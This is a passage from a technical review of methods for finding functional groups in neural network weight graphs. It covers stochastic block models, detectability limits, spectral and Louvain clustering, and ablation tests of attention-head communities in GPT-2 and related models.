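where $b$ is the grouping and $e$ the table of edge counts between groups. The second term is the length of the grouping and the counts, and the first is what it takes to specify the graph once those are known. The grouping with the shortest description is also the most probable one in the Bayesian sense, as *Differences in collaboration structures and impact among prominent researchers* (2022) points out.

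A simple code for the two triangles specifies each node's group label, then the edge count for each pair of groups, then the graph itself from among those with these counts.

| Groups | Labels | Edge counts | Which graph | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 4.0 | 12.7 | 16.7 |
| Two triangles | 6.0 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| Six single nodes | 15.5 | 15.0 | 0 | 30.5 |

*Regular Partitions and Their Use in Structural Pattern Recognition* (2019) notes that any graph can be written with one bit per pair of nodes. The six nodes here need only 15 bits that way, and they are too few for grouping to shorten the description, even with the grouping that looks obvious. For two fully connected groups of ten nodes joined by a single edge, the grouped description takes about 44 bits, compared with 190 at one bit per pair.

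With $B$ groups and $m$ edges, the table of counts has $B(B+1)/2$ entries and takes roughly $\tfrac12B^2\log_2m$ bits to encode. In a graph with 1,000 edges, going from 30 groups to 31 adds 31 entries of about 10 bits each. A small but real group will therefore stay merged with a larger one unless splitting it off saves about 310 bits elsewhere. *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (2017), a review of the field, discusses this underfitting as a "resolution limit" alongside the nested SBM.

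The nested version treats the groups as nodes of a smaller graph, with the counts as its edges, and describes that graph with another SBM. It repeats this until only one group remains. If 30 groups connect in a regular pattern, a few groups of groups can describe the pattern much more briefly than 465 separate counts would. An extra level is kept only if it shortens the total description. *Differences in collaboration structures and impact among prominent researchers* fitted plain and degree-corrected models to each of its networks, with and without nesting, and the nested degree-corrected model gave the shortest description every time.

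### Comparison with group penalties

With a group lasso, or a shared gate on all the edges of a head, the researcher has to name the groups before the search starts. The method can then delete a whole group, and when the loss measures the network's output, the surviving groups have some connection to the behaviour. An SBM infers the groups from the edges but deletes nothing, and its likelihood measures only how well the groups predict the edges. An SBM fitted to the weights of the four-neuron network from earlier could not detect that the weight of 10 carries no information on the task.

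An SBM and a learned mask could be combined. The SBM would propose groups, and the mask, with one gate per group, would test them on a task. This might help when a behaviour's parts are spread across several heads or layers, where penalties on the architecture's own units do badly. But it would only work if those parts also have similar connections, an assumption the SBM can't check.

### When are groups too faint to find?

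Groups can exist and still leave no usable trace in the graph. Take $q$ groups of equal size in a large sparse graph where each node has $c$ neighbours on average. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the number of nodes times the chance of an edge within a group, and $c_{\text{out}}$ the same for two different groups. Decelle and colleagues found that the groups are easy to detect if

$$|c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}|>q\sqrt c .$$

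These two numbers are not counts of neighbours. A node has on average $c_{\text{in}}/q$ neighbours in its own group and $c_{\text{out}}/q$ in each other group. With two groups and a mean of four neighbours, the difference must exceed $2\sqrt4=4$:

| $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ | Neighbours in own group | Neighbours in other group | Difference | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
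| 7 and 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 6 | Yes |

In the first row, nodes are clearly more likely to connect to others in their own group, but no algorithm can recover the groups better than chance, however large the graph is.

The reason is that information about groups fades along paths. A neighbour's group is a clue to a node's own, and each further step multiplies the strength of the clue by $\lambda=(c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})/(qc)$. There are about $c^d$ nodes at distance $d$, and their clues are independent, so the variance of the combined clue is proportional to $c^d\lambda^{2d}=(c\lambda^2)^d$. When $c_{\text{in}}=5$ and $c_{\text{out}}=3$, $\lambda$ is 0.25 and $c\lambda^2$ is 0.25, so distant nodes contribute almost nothing. When $c_{\text{in}}=7$ and $c_{\text{out}}=1$, $\lambda$ is 0.75 and $c\lambda^2$ is 2.25, so the clues add up. Setting $c\lambda^2>1$ gives the condition above. This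 argument comes from statistical physics and isn't a full proof, but *Detectability thresholds of general modular graphs* (Kawamoto and Kabashima, 2016) cites later rigorous work by Mossel, Neeman and Sly, among others.

On a common benchmark with four groups and a mean of 16 neighbours per node, the groups can be detected only when a node has more than 7 neighbours in its own group. Researchers had expected more than 4 to be enough.

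Groups are easier to detect in dense graphs. With two groups and 100 neighbours per node, the limit is reached when about 55 of a node's neighbours are in its own group and 45 are in the other. The limit therefore matters most for weight graphs after a severe threshold and for weight-sparse models like those of Gao and colleagues, whose neurons can have very few connections. Below the limit, an algorithm will still return groups, and they will look like real structure.

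Groups with no internal edges can also be detectable in principle over a wide range of average neighbour counts where no known fast algorithm finds them. With five such groups, detection becomes possible at an average of 13.2 neighbours, but known fast algorithms succeed only from 16, and the gap widens as the number of groups grows. Kawamoto and Kabashima studied more general patterns, where each group connects densely to several others. In one of these, the groups were undetectable at an average of four neighbours, even when almost no edges fell outside the pattern.

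All these results assume that units in every group have the same average number of neighbours. If the averages differ, a unit's number of neighbours is a clue to its group. In a layered network, that clue may only reveal the unit's layer, which we already know.

### Why are layered networks different?

Most community detection methods, including the usual spectral and Louvain clustering, look for groups with more edges inside than between them. But units in the same layer of a simple feed-forward network have no edges between them. Modularity, a standard score for communities, is the share of edges inside groups minus the share expected if edges were placed at random while each node kept its number of neighbours. If three inputs each connect to all three outputs, grouping the units by layer gives a modularity of $0-0.5=-0.5$, and no grouping scores above 0.

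An SBM avoids this difficulty by setting the probability of an edge to 0 within groups and 1 between them, which gives the graph a likelihood of 1. But the resulting groups are just the layers, which the researcher already knows. To learn anything new, the researcher has to take the likelihood's product only over pairs of nodes that the architecture allows to connect, and keep each group within one layer.

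How much this matters depends on the architecture. If 144 units sit in 12 equal layers and connect only to the next layer, 85% of the 10,296 pairs can't have an edge. In GPT-2 small, each of the 144 heads can connect to heads in every later layer through the residual stream, so only the 792 pairs within the same layer (8%) can't have an edge. Ordinary community detection is still useful for finding subnetworks that span several layers, because those have edges inside them.

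### Grouping units by what they connect to

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, made an early attempt to group the units of each layer separately. They trained small networks with an L1 penalty, kept the weights above a threshold in absolute value, and put units together if they connected to the same units in the layers before and after. With $A_{ik}=1$ for a connection from unit $i$ in the previous layer to unit $k$, and $B_{kj}=1$ for one from $k$ to unit $j$ in the next, the probability that $k$ belongs to group $c$ satisfies

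$$q_{kc}\propto\pi_c\prod_i\tau_{ci}^{A_{ik}}\prod_j\tau_{cj}'^{\,B_{kj}} .$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of units in group $c$, $\tau_{ci}$ is the probability that a connection into group $c$ starts at unit $i$, and $\tau'_{cj}$ is the probability that a connection out of group $c$ ends at unit $j$. The algorithm alternates between updating the memberships and updating these probabilities.

Suppose two groups of equal size differ only in their inputs. Group 1 gets 45% of its connections from each of inputs 1 and 2 and 5% from each of inputs 3 and 4, and group 2 has the reverse pattern. The odds that a unit connected to inputs 1 and 2 belongs to group 1 are then $0.45^2$ to $0.05^2$, or 81 to 1.

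This model is related to the stochastic block model (SBM) but has many more parameters, because it records each group's connections to individual units instead of to other groups. After fitting it, the researcher draws a single "bundled" connection between two groups if the fraction of possible connections that exist between them exceeds another threshold.

To test the method, they generated data from three independent networks with 15 units per layer and trained one network with 45 units per layer on the combined data. The method separated the trained network into the original three parts. When they added bundles of connections between the three data-generating networks, the separation was still almost correct with up to seven bundles, but not with eight or more. This 2017 test used one hidden layer. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and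 Kashino, 2018) repeated it with two hidden layers and recorded positive and negative connections separately. The method again found three groups in each layer.

These cases are easy because the three parts compute unrelated functions and the L1 penalty favours removing connections between them during training. But in a language model, a circuit's components also contribute to many other behaviours.

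The 2018 paper also measured what each group does by replacing the activations of all its units at once with their means over the training data, then recording how much each output changed. This method avoids the threshold on bundled connections, which had strongly affected the resulting picture. In the planted test, each group affected only the outputs of its own subnetwork. But in a network that classified drawings of ten shapes, several groups in the same layer had similar roles, so groups with different connections did not always have different functions.

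In the 2017 experiments, higher modularity (in a version based on shared neighbours) also tended to go with lower test error. The correlation was as strong as −0.72 on synthetic data, but only −0.03 for a network trained on statistics about Japanese municipalities.

By 2017, network analysis already had methods of statistical model selection for judging such groups. Aicher and colleagues had chosen the number of groups by comparing Bayesian model likelihoods, and Yan (2016), in *Bayesian Model Selection of Stochastic Block Models*, had proposed a framework for choosing both the number of groups and whether to correct for degree. Either method would have needed adapting to layers, but Watanabe and colleagues were too pessimistic when they wrote in 2017 that no such method existed.

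### Clustering by inputs and outputs

Later in 2018, Watanabe's *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* replaced the connections with a list of each hidden unit's correlations with every input and output of the network. For handwritten digits of 14 by 14 pixels, there are 196 inputs and 10 outputs, so each unit has 206 correlations. The method treats two units whose correlations all have opposite signs as doing the same job, so it first flips signs to align them.

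It then starts with every unit as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters $C$ and $C'$ with the lowest cost,

$$\frac{|C|\,|C'|}{|C|+|C'|}\,\|\bar v_C-\bar v_{C'}\|^2 ,$$

where $|C|$ is the number of units in a cluster and $\bar v_C$ their average list of correlations. This is Ward's method, and it yields a tree with every possible number of clusters. In the digit network, one of the four largest clusters had a positive correlation with the output for "6" and a negative one with the output for "7". In a network that predicted vegetable prices, three clusters had similar correlations with the outputs but drew on different months of past prices.

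The tree removes the need to fix the number of clusters in advance, but the reader still has to choose which level to use, and Watanabe left that problem open. The method is also not a block model. It works on activations, so it can group two units because they respond to the same inputs, even if later layers use only one of them.

### Using blocks to generate attention

Cho, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers meet Stochastic Block Models*, reverse the usual direction. Instead of fitting an SBM to a finished graph, they train a transformer in which every head has its own mixed-membership SBM and uses it to draw a sparse attention graph for each input. The chance of an edge from query $i$ to key $j$ is

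$$p(i,j)=\hat Q_i\,\hat S\,\hat K_j^\top ,$$

where $\hat Q_i$ and $\hat K_j$ are the memberships of the two tokens in 128 clusters and $\hat S$ holds the connection rates between clusters. A small network computes the memberships from the head's queries and keys. The head then calculates attention only for the sampled edges.

Cho and colleagues use a block model to save computation. An input of 4,000 tokens has 16 million pairs of positions, and the gates of Lei and colleagues need a score for every pair, but the block memberships take only about a million numbers. Training uses straight-through gradients, which reach only the sampled edges, so Cho and colleagues add 0.01 to every edge's probability so that dropped edges can be sampled again.

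On five tasks with long inputs, the average accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 59.3% for full attention. The heads kept 19–29% of the edges, depending on the task, with no penalty on the number kept. The strongest penalty tested reduced this to 1–11%, with an average accuracy of 59.4%. These models had only two layers with two heads each. On four language tasks with a larger model, scores ranged from 1.4 points below full attention to 0.5 points above, with 13.5% of the edges kept on average. Graphics processors also handle the irregular masks inefficiently, so the model could run more slowly than an ordinary one even while using less memory.

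In one synthetic task, the model had to mark every number that appears more than once in a list, which a single head can do only by comparing all pairs. The SBM moved towards full attention and the loss reached zero, so the block structure doesn't force a head to be sparse when the task requires dense attention.

Cho and colleagues evaluated accuracy and computation, but not whether people can interpret the clusters. The connection rates $\hat S$ stay fixed after training, so a researcher could list the tokens that join each cluster and see which clusters attend to which. This analysis would describe a model trained with blocks built in, and the groups would contain tokens, not heads or neurons.

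### Fitting a block model to an existing transformer

None of these studies fits a block model to the weights, attention patterns or attribution graphs of an ordinary trained transformer. Other studies may have done so in 2025 or 2026, but we have not checked the literature from those years.

The heads of GPT-2 small would be a reasonable place to start. Wang's scores between heads give a weighted graph with 9,504 possible edges, and a weighted SBM could be fitted to them without thresholding. With 10 groups and directed edges, there are up to 100 ordered pairs of groups, or about 95 scores per pair on average. With 30 groups there are only about 11 per pair, so the data would support a fairly coarse grouping at best. The standard likelihood would also treat the scores as independent given the groups, even though every score for a head depends on the same few matrices.

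## Do the weights of trained networks form functional groups?

Researchers have clustered the weight graphs of trained networks with simpler methods than block models, first in small image classifiers and more recently in transformers. A cluster helps find circuits only if its members perform a function together. Researchers usually test this by removing the whole cluster and measuring what the network can no longer do.

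### Scoring a grouping and finding a good one

The normalised cut adds up, over all groups, the share of each group's connection weight that leads out of the group:

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)} .$$

$W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges between group $X_i$ and the rest of the graph. The volume $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of all edge weights at the group's nodes, so it counts each edge inside the group twice. With $k$ groups, the score ranges from 0 to $k$, and lower scores are better.

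For a graph with weighted edges, modularity is

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big(w_{ij}-\frac{s_is_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(c_i,c_j) .$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between nodes $i$ and $j$, $s_i$ is the total weight at node $i$, $m$ is the total weight in the graph, and $\delta$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise. For the two triangles joined by one edge, grouping by triangle gives a normalised cut of $\tfrac17+\tfrac17=0.29$ and a modularity of 0.36. The mixed grouping from the likelihood example has a normalised cut of 1.43 and a modularity of −0.21.

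No known fast method always finds the lowest normalised cut, so spectral clustering solves an easier version in which each node gets real-valued coordinates instead of a group label. It computes the $k$ eigenvectors of $I-D^{-1}A$ with the smallest eigenvalues, where $A$ holds the edge weights and $D$ the total weight at each node. Each node's entries in these eigenvectors are its coordinates, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups nearby points. In the two-triangle graph, the first eigenvector is constant and the second is $(1,\,1,\,0.59,\,-0.59,\,-1,\,-1)$, so the second coordinate is positive for one triangle and negative for the other.

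The Louvain algorithm, which Blondel and colleagues introduced in 2008, directly increases modularity, $Q$. Every node starts as its own group. The algorithm moves each node to whichever neighbouring group increases $Q$ most, until no move increases it further, then merges each group into a single node and repeats the process. The number of groups need not be set in advance, but the result can depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes.

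### Clusters of neurons in image classifiers

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) applied spectral clustering to image classifiers. They treated each neuron, or each channel in convolutional networks, as a node and used the absolute values of the network's weights as edge weights. They divided each network into 12 clusters and computed the normalised cut. Because any uneven set of weights can be clustered to some extent, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered the shuffled networks as a null model.

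In fully connected networks, pruning 90% of the weights lowered the normalised cut, but much of that drop also appeared in the shuffled networks, which are equally sparse. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also made networks more clusterable than their shuffles, which is surprising because it should encourage neurons to rely on many inputs. In small convolutional networks, pruning did not make the networks more clusterable than their shuffles. Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles.

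The differences can be reliable and still small. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper that this work replaced, used 4 clusters and 320 shuffles, with ten pruned networks per row:

| Images | Dropout | Normalised cut, trained | Normalised cut, shuffled | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
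| Handwritten digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Small photographs | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Small photographs | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Dividing by 4 gives the average share of a cluster's weight that leaves the cluster. For networks trained on the digits with dropout, this share is 46%, compared with 51% after shuffling.

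The same paper trained networks on random images with random labels. When the networks couldn't learn the labels, they were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When they memorised 3,000 labels, all ten networks were more clusterable than every one of their shuffles, with an average cut of 1.88, the same as for networks trained on clothing images. Clusters therefore seem to come from learning and not from the optimiser alone. But random labels contain no natural sub-tasks, so a cluster isn't necessarily a functional part.

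Filan and colleagues did find a link with sub-tasks in another test, in which they trained networks on pairs of digits shown side by side. Networks that had to add two different digits were more clusterable than networks that saw two digits of the same class, but only relative to their shuffles, not in absolute terms.

### What happens when a cluster is removed?

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used lesions to test the clusters. They split each cluster by layer, disabled the neurons in one piece at a time, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from disabling 19 random sets of the same size in the same layer.

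They summarised the results in two ways. The Fisher statistic is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is a cluster's rank among the random sets, with low values for the most damaging. It is about 0.98 by chance and rises when unusually many clusters rank near the top. The effect measure averages $2x/(x+\mu)$, with $x$ the damage from a cluster and $\mu$ the mean damage from its random sets, so 1 means no difference. These are the results for clusters computed from the weights of the whole network:

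| Network | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

An effect measure of 1.21 corresponds to about 50% more damage than a random set causes, and 0.68 to about half the damage. So in three of the five networks, the typical cluster mattered less than random neurons, even though more clusters than expected were among the most damaging. This can happen when a few clusters are crucial and many hardly matter.

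The clusters didn't specialise in particular classes either. On average, removing a cluster harmed performance more evenly across classes than removing random neurons did. Hod and colleagues found better evidence that neurons in a cluster respond to similar input features, since a single optimised image could often strongly activate the whole cluster. They recommend the method for choosing which groups to investigate, and these results support little more than that.

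### A communication map of every head

For transformers, the edges can be the scores $C$ from Wang's communication map, which Wang calls coupling coefficients. For two heads, $C$ is the composition score that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021. The earlier head's write matrix is $W_OW_V$. The later head's read matrix is $W_Q^\top W_K$ if it uses the signal in its keys, the transpose of that if it uses the signal in its queries, and its own $W_OW_V$ if it uses the signal in its values. Each pair of heads therefore has three possible edges, which gives 28,512 for the 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small.

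The score combines direction and strength. Let $q_\ell$ be the share of the writer's squared weight on its $\ell$-th output direction, $p_k$ the same share for the reader's $k$-th input direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between the two. Then

$$C^2=\sum_{k,\ell}p_k\,q_\ell\cos^2\theta_{k\ell} .$$

Suppose two heads, a writer and a reader, use the same two directions. If the writer's shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the reader's are 0.8 and 0.2, $C^2$ is $0.72+0.02=0.74$. If the reader's shares are instead 0.2 and 0.8, $C^2$ falls to $0.18+0.08=0.26$.

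The formula also explains why the chance level is $1/d$. In a stream of width $d$, the squared cosines between a random direction and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$. $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines, so under a random rotation it averages $1/d$ too, whatever the shares. For GPT-2 small that is $1/768$, or 0.0013. The spread around this average depends on the shares:

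$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2]=\frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2-\frac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2-\frac1d\Big).$$

### Why the chance level can't select edges

Dividing a pair's distance from $1/d$ by this standard deviation gives a z-score. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, only about 2% of pairs score above 2 and another 2% below −2. After training, the figures are very different:

| Channel | Above 2 | Below −2 |
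|---|---|---|
| Keys | 55% | 34% |
| Queries | 61% | 27% |
| Values | 25% | 65% |

On average, 47% of the pairs are coupled significantly above chance, and keeping all of them would leave a graph nearly as hard to read as the original. Pairs below chance use directions closer to perpendicular than random ones. In Pythia-160m, whose training checkpoints are public, many pairs were coupled above chance by step 1,000, while most of the below-chance coupling developed later.

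This many pairs pass because the random rotation is a very weak baseline. If two heads spread their weight evenly over 64 directions each, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.00003, so a $C^2$ only 4% above average has a z-score of 2. Real heads are less even, which increases the standard deviation, but trained heads also share preferred directions in the residual stream, and a random rotation destroys this alignment.

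Wang therefore selects edges with an empirical null model, which asks whether a pair is unusual among trained pairs of the same kind. Each of the three channels has its own comparison group at each distance in layers, 33 groups in all. The score is

$$z=\frac{C-\mathrm{median}}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation from the group's median. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sets a cutoff so that the expected share of false discoveries is at most 5% in each channel. It keeps 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates, or 3.7%. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would have removed 61% of these, because the strongest edges inflate the standard deviation that is meant to describe ordinary pairs.

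A false discovery here is an ordinary pair that happened to score high, and such a pair may well exchange some information. The procedure assumes that most pairs in each group are ordinary, so it can't detect a connection that most of them share.

### Five communities, one of them tested

To cluster the heads, Wang ignored edge direction and linked two heads if the procedure had selected any of their three channels, weighting each link by the number of channels selected. The largest connected component has 133 heads and 717 links. The Louvain algorithm divides it into communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a modularity of 0.283.

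Wang does not report the modularity of randomised versions of this graph, which is needed to interpret the score because Louvain also finds groups in random graphs. A random graph with 133 nodes and 717 links has a modularity of about 0.27, according to a 2004 approximation by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral. The approximation ignores link weights and layers, so a proper baseline would rewire Wang's own graph, but Wang's 0.283 is not evidence of strong communities. The agreement between runs is more encouraging. Over ten random seeds, nine runs found five communities and one found six. The adjusted Rand index between the first run and the others averaged 0.84, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement.

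Each community spanned at least eight of the 12 layers, so the communities do not simply match the layers. In every run, one community contained all five of the model's main induction heads and two of the three name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the Mary-and-John task.

Wang tested this 30-head community on copying. Each prompt contains 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. The intact model's loss is 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40 that can come only from copying. Wang then fixed the outputs of various heads at their means and measured how much of this gain disappeared:

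| Heads fixed | Number | Gain destroyed | Median of five matched random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Other members of the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| All but the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer. The middle three rows show that ablating L4H11 alone, which attends to the previous token and so prepares the input for induction heads, has little effect. Ablating the other 24 heads removes 13.5% of the gain, less than the 36.1% removed by one of their random sets. Ablating all 25 removes 72.9%, so some of the 24 probably take over when L4H11 stops working. A search that ablates one head at a time would miss these backups, but a grouping computed only from weights put them in the same group as L4H11.

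This is good evidence that the community is necessary for copying in GPT-2 small. Wang didn't test whether it is sufficient. The ablation also raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.51, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 40%, so these heads do more than copy.

The result is less clear in some of the other models:

| Model | Community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Controls matched by layer | Controls matched by size |
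|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 heads | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The original result replicates well in GPT-2 medium. GPT-Neo is uninformative because almost any ablation breaks it, as Wang acknowledges. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 heads, 43% of the total, and its layer-matched controls had to include 222 of the community's members. The size-matched controls still support the community's boundary, but the group is far too large to interpret as a circuit.

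Wang chose this community because its function was known. The other four have no reported function and no ablation results, so they show only that Louvain can divide the rest of the graph. One could ablate each of the five communities and test a range of behaviours, such as copying, choosing pronouns and recalling facts. If ablating each community damaged a different set of behaviours, the weights would contain functional groups in a general sense. A stricter control for the one tested community would ablate the 25 heads most strongly coupled to the induction heads, chosen without clustering, instead of random heads. If this did as much damage as ablating the community, the edges alone would be enough to find the important heads and the clustering would add nothing.

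### Neurons and shared directions

The map also covers neurons, for which $C$ is the absolute cosine between one neuron's output direction and another's input direction. In GPT-2 small, 2,066 of the 623 million pairs have a cosine of at least 0.5; random directions would give none. On ordinary text, these pairs' activations have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. When Wang held fixed the 1,000 neurons most strongly coupled to the induction heads, 19.5% of the copying gain disappeared, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons.

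Wang also pooled the couplings of all heads to find directions that many heads share, and deleted two of these directions from the residual stream at every layer. Deleting them destroyed 82–96% of the copying gain in six models, while deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. In GPT-2 small, the loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6, much less than when Wang deleted the two leading directions of the model's activations. In the three Pythia models it rose by 8 to 10, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of thousands. These models lost much more than copying, so the term "induction-critical" fits the GPT-2 models better.

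### Can one score per pair miss a connection?

Attention heads may communicate through a very small part of their weights. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found the signals between particular heads of the Mary-and-John circuit in subspaces of one or two dimensions, for queries and values but not for keys. They could control these signals by intervening on them.

A channel that narrow barely changes the coupling coefficient. If two heads have 64 equally strong directions each, and share exactly one of them while the rest are random, $C^2$ is about 0.0015, compared with 0.0013 by chance. This pair would have a z-score of almost 8 against the rotation null, but it might not stand out among trained pairs. The empirical null that makes the map readable could therefore leave out real connections like those Merullo and colleagues found.

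Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that the composition score depends too much on each head's few strongest directions. Their projection kernel ignores strength and measures only how far two subspaces overlap:

$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i .$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles, found by matching the closest pair of directions first, then the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. In the example with two shared directions, the kernel would be 2, its maximum, even if the reader's shares were swapped between the directions.

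In GPT-2 small, the kernel and the composition score have a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either score. Selecting pairs that are high on at least one score lowers the correlation, which explains part of the drop, but the strongest edges do differ. The kernel's top 20 edges per channel include several known connections, such as those from previous-token heads to induction heads, and they join heads with known functions more often than the composition score's top edges do. The value channel remains hard to interpret. Wang's reason for keeping the strengths is also sound, since a direction that a head hardly amplifies carries little signal. Agreement with known heads can't show which score is better for finding unknown ones.

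### Communities from co-activation

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) groups heads by behaviour instead of weights. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu records every head's largest attention weight at one position and marks the head as focused if this is above its own median. Xu then uses logistic regression to predict each head's state from all the others, much as in neighbourhood selection, and spectral clustering to group heads with strong coefficients. The search is not fully unsupervised, because Xu uses labels of known head types to choose the number of clusters and which cluster to test.

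Xu sets the chosen cluster's outputs to zero and compares the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of heads. The chosen clusters passed all four tests on two ordinary billion-parameter models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B. The cluster with the cleanest separation has five heads, all in the first layer of OLMo. Removing it raised the loss on a copying task by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random heads from the same layer. But the intact model got only 1% of these examples right, and its loss of 9.47 was not far below the 10.8 expected from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, so the ablation provides little evidence about copying.

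In one test, Xu reports a z-score of −52.5 for the correct token's score but only 1.95 for the loss, and takes the gap as a sign that later components compensate. That may be right, but the z-scores were calculated with a standard deviation from five random sets, which is too uncertain to support such large values.

The test failed on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its 64 expert networks per layer. Clustering the heads on all inputs together found nothing, so Xu sorted the inputs by the experts they used and clustered the heads separately for each set. The best grouping matched the known head types about three standard deviations better than groupings from randomly sorted inputs did. But when Xu removed the chosen community, the model's predictions improved, and they improved more on inputs outside the set where Xu had found the community.

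## In what ways do weight graphs break the assumptions of these methods?

Block models and clustering methods come from the study of networks such as friendships and food webs, where each edge is an observation. In a weight graph, each edge is a parameter whose size depends partly on how the network stores its computation. A block model can allow for the missing edges within a layer, but other violations of these methods' assumptions are harder to correct.

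### One function, many weight graphs

A ReLU neuron outputs its input sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying its input weights and bias by 10 makes its output ten times as large, and dividing its output weights by 10 cancels this change. The network computes the same function, but the edges into the neuron look ten times as strong and the edges out of it look a tenth as strong.

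This can change the clusters. Take a chain of five ReLU neurons, A → B → H → C → D, in which every weight is 1, and split it into two groups. By the normalised cut, H fits equally well with A and B or with C and D, until someone rescales it:

| Version of H | Weight into H | Weight out of H | Cut with H in the first group | Cut with H in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
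| Input × 10, output ÷ 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.65 |
| Input ÷ 10, output × 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.65 | 0.05 |

A score of 0.05 looks like an almost perfect separation, yet rescaling can produce it on either side of H.

One option is to fix the scale by a rule, such as giving each neuron's input and output weight vectors the same length. Training with an L2 penalty already pushes ReLU neurons towards this balance, because $s^2a^2+b^2/s^2$ is smallest when the two terms are equal. Another option is to ignore scale, as Wang's coupling coefficient does, but then a neuron with hardly any effect can look as well connected as an important one. GPT-2's neurons use a smoother function than ReLU, so rescaling them preserves the network only approximately. In Llama's gated MLPs, each neuron multiplies a gate by a second, purely linear sum, so the weights of that sum can be rescaled exactly.

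Attention heads have much more freedom. A head compares a query $q$ and a key $k$ only through their dot product, and for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(M^{-\top}q)^\top(Mk)=q^\top M^{-1}Mk=q^\top k .$$

Suppose a head has two query channels and two key channels, each reading one channel of the residual stream. Replacing the keys $(k_1,k_2)$ with $(k_1+k_2,\,k_2)$ and the queries $(q_1,q_2)$ with $(q_1,\,q_2-q_1)$ leaves the dot product at $q_1k_1+q_2k_2$, but the weight graph now has six edges instead of four. The query and key channels of a dense model are therefore poor nodes. Sparse training makes them more meaningful, because most other changes of basis that preserve the dot product would fill the matrices with nonzero weights.

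Rotary embeddings, which many newer models use to represent position, remove most of this freedom for queries and keys. They rotate pairs of channels by an angle that depends on the distance between two tokens, so the score becomes $q_i^\top R(i-j)\,k_j$. A change of basis then preserves the scores only if $M$ commutes with every rotation $R$. If a head rotates all 64 of its channels, in 32 pairs that turn at different speeds, $M$ must consist of 32 separate two-by-two blocks, each a rotation times a scale factor. That leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Rotary embeddings don't rotate values and outputs, so those keep the full freedom.

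The usual fix is to use the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_OW_V$, which do not depend on the choice of $M$. Wang's scores between heads already use these products.

### Edges that determine each other

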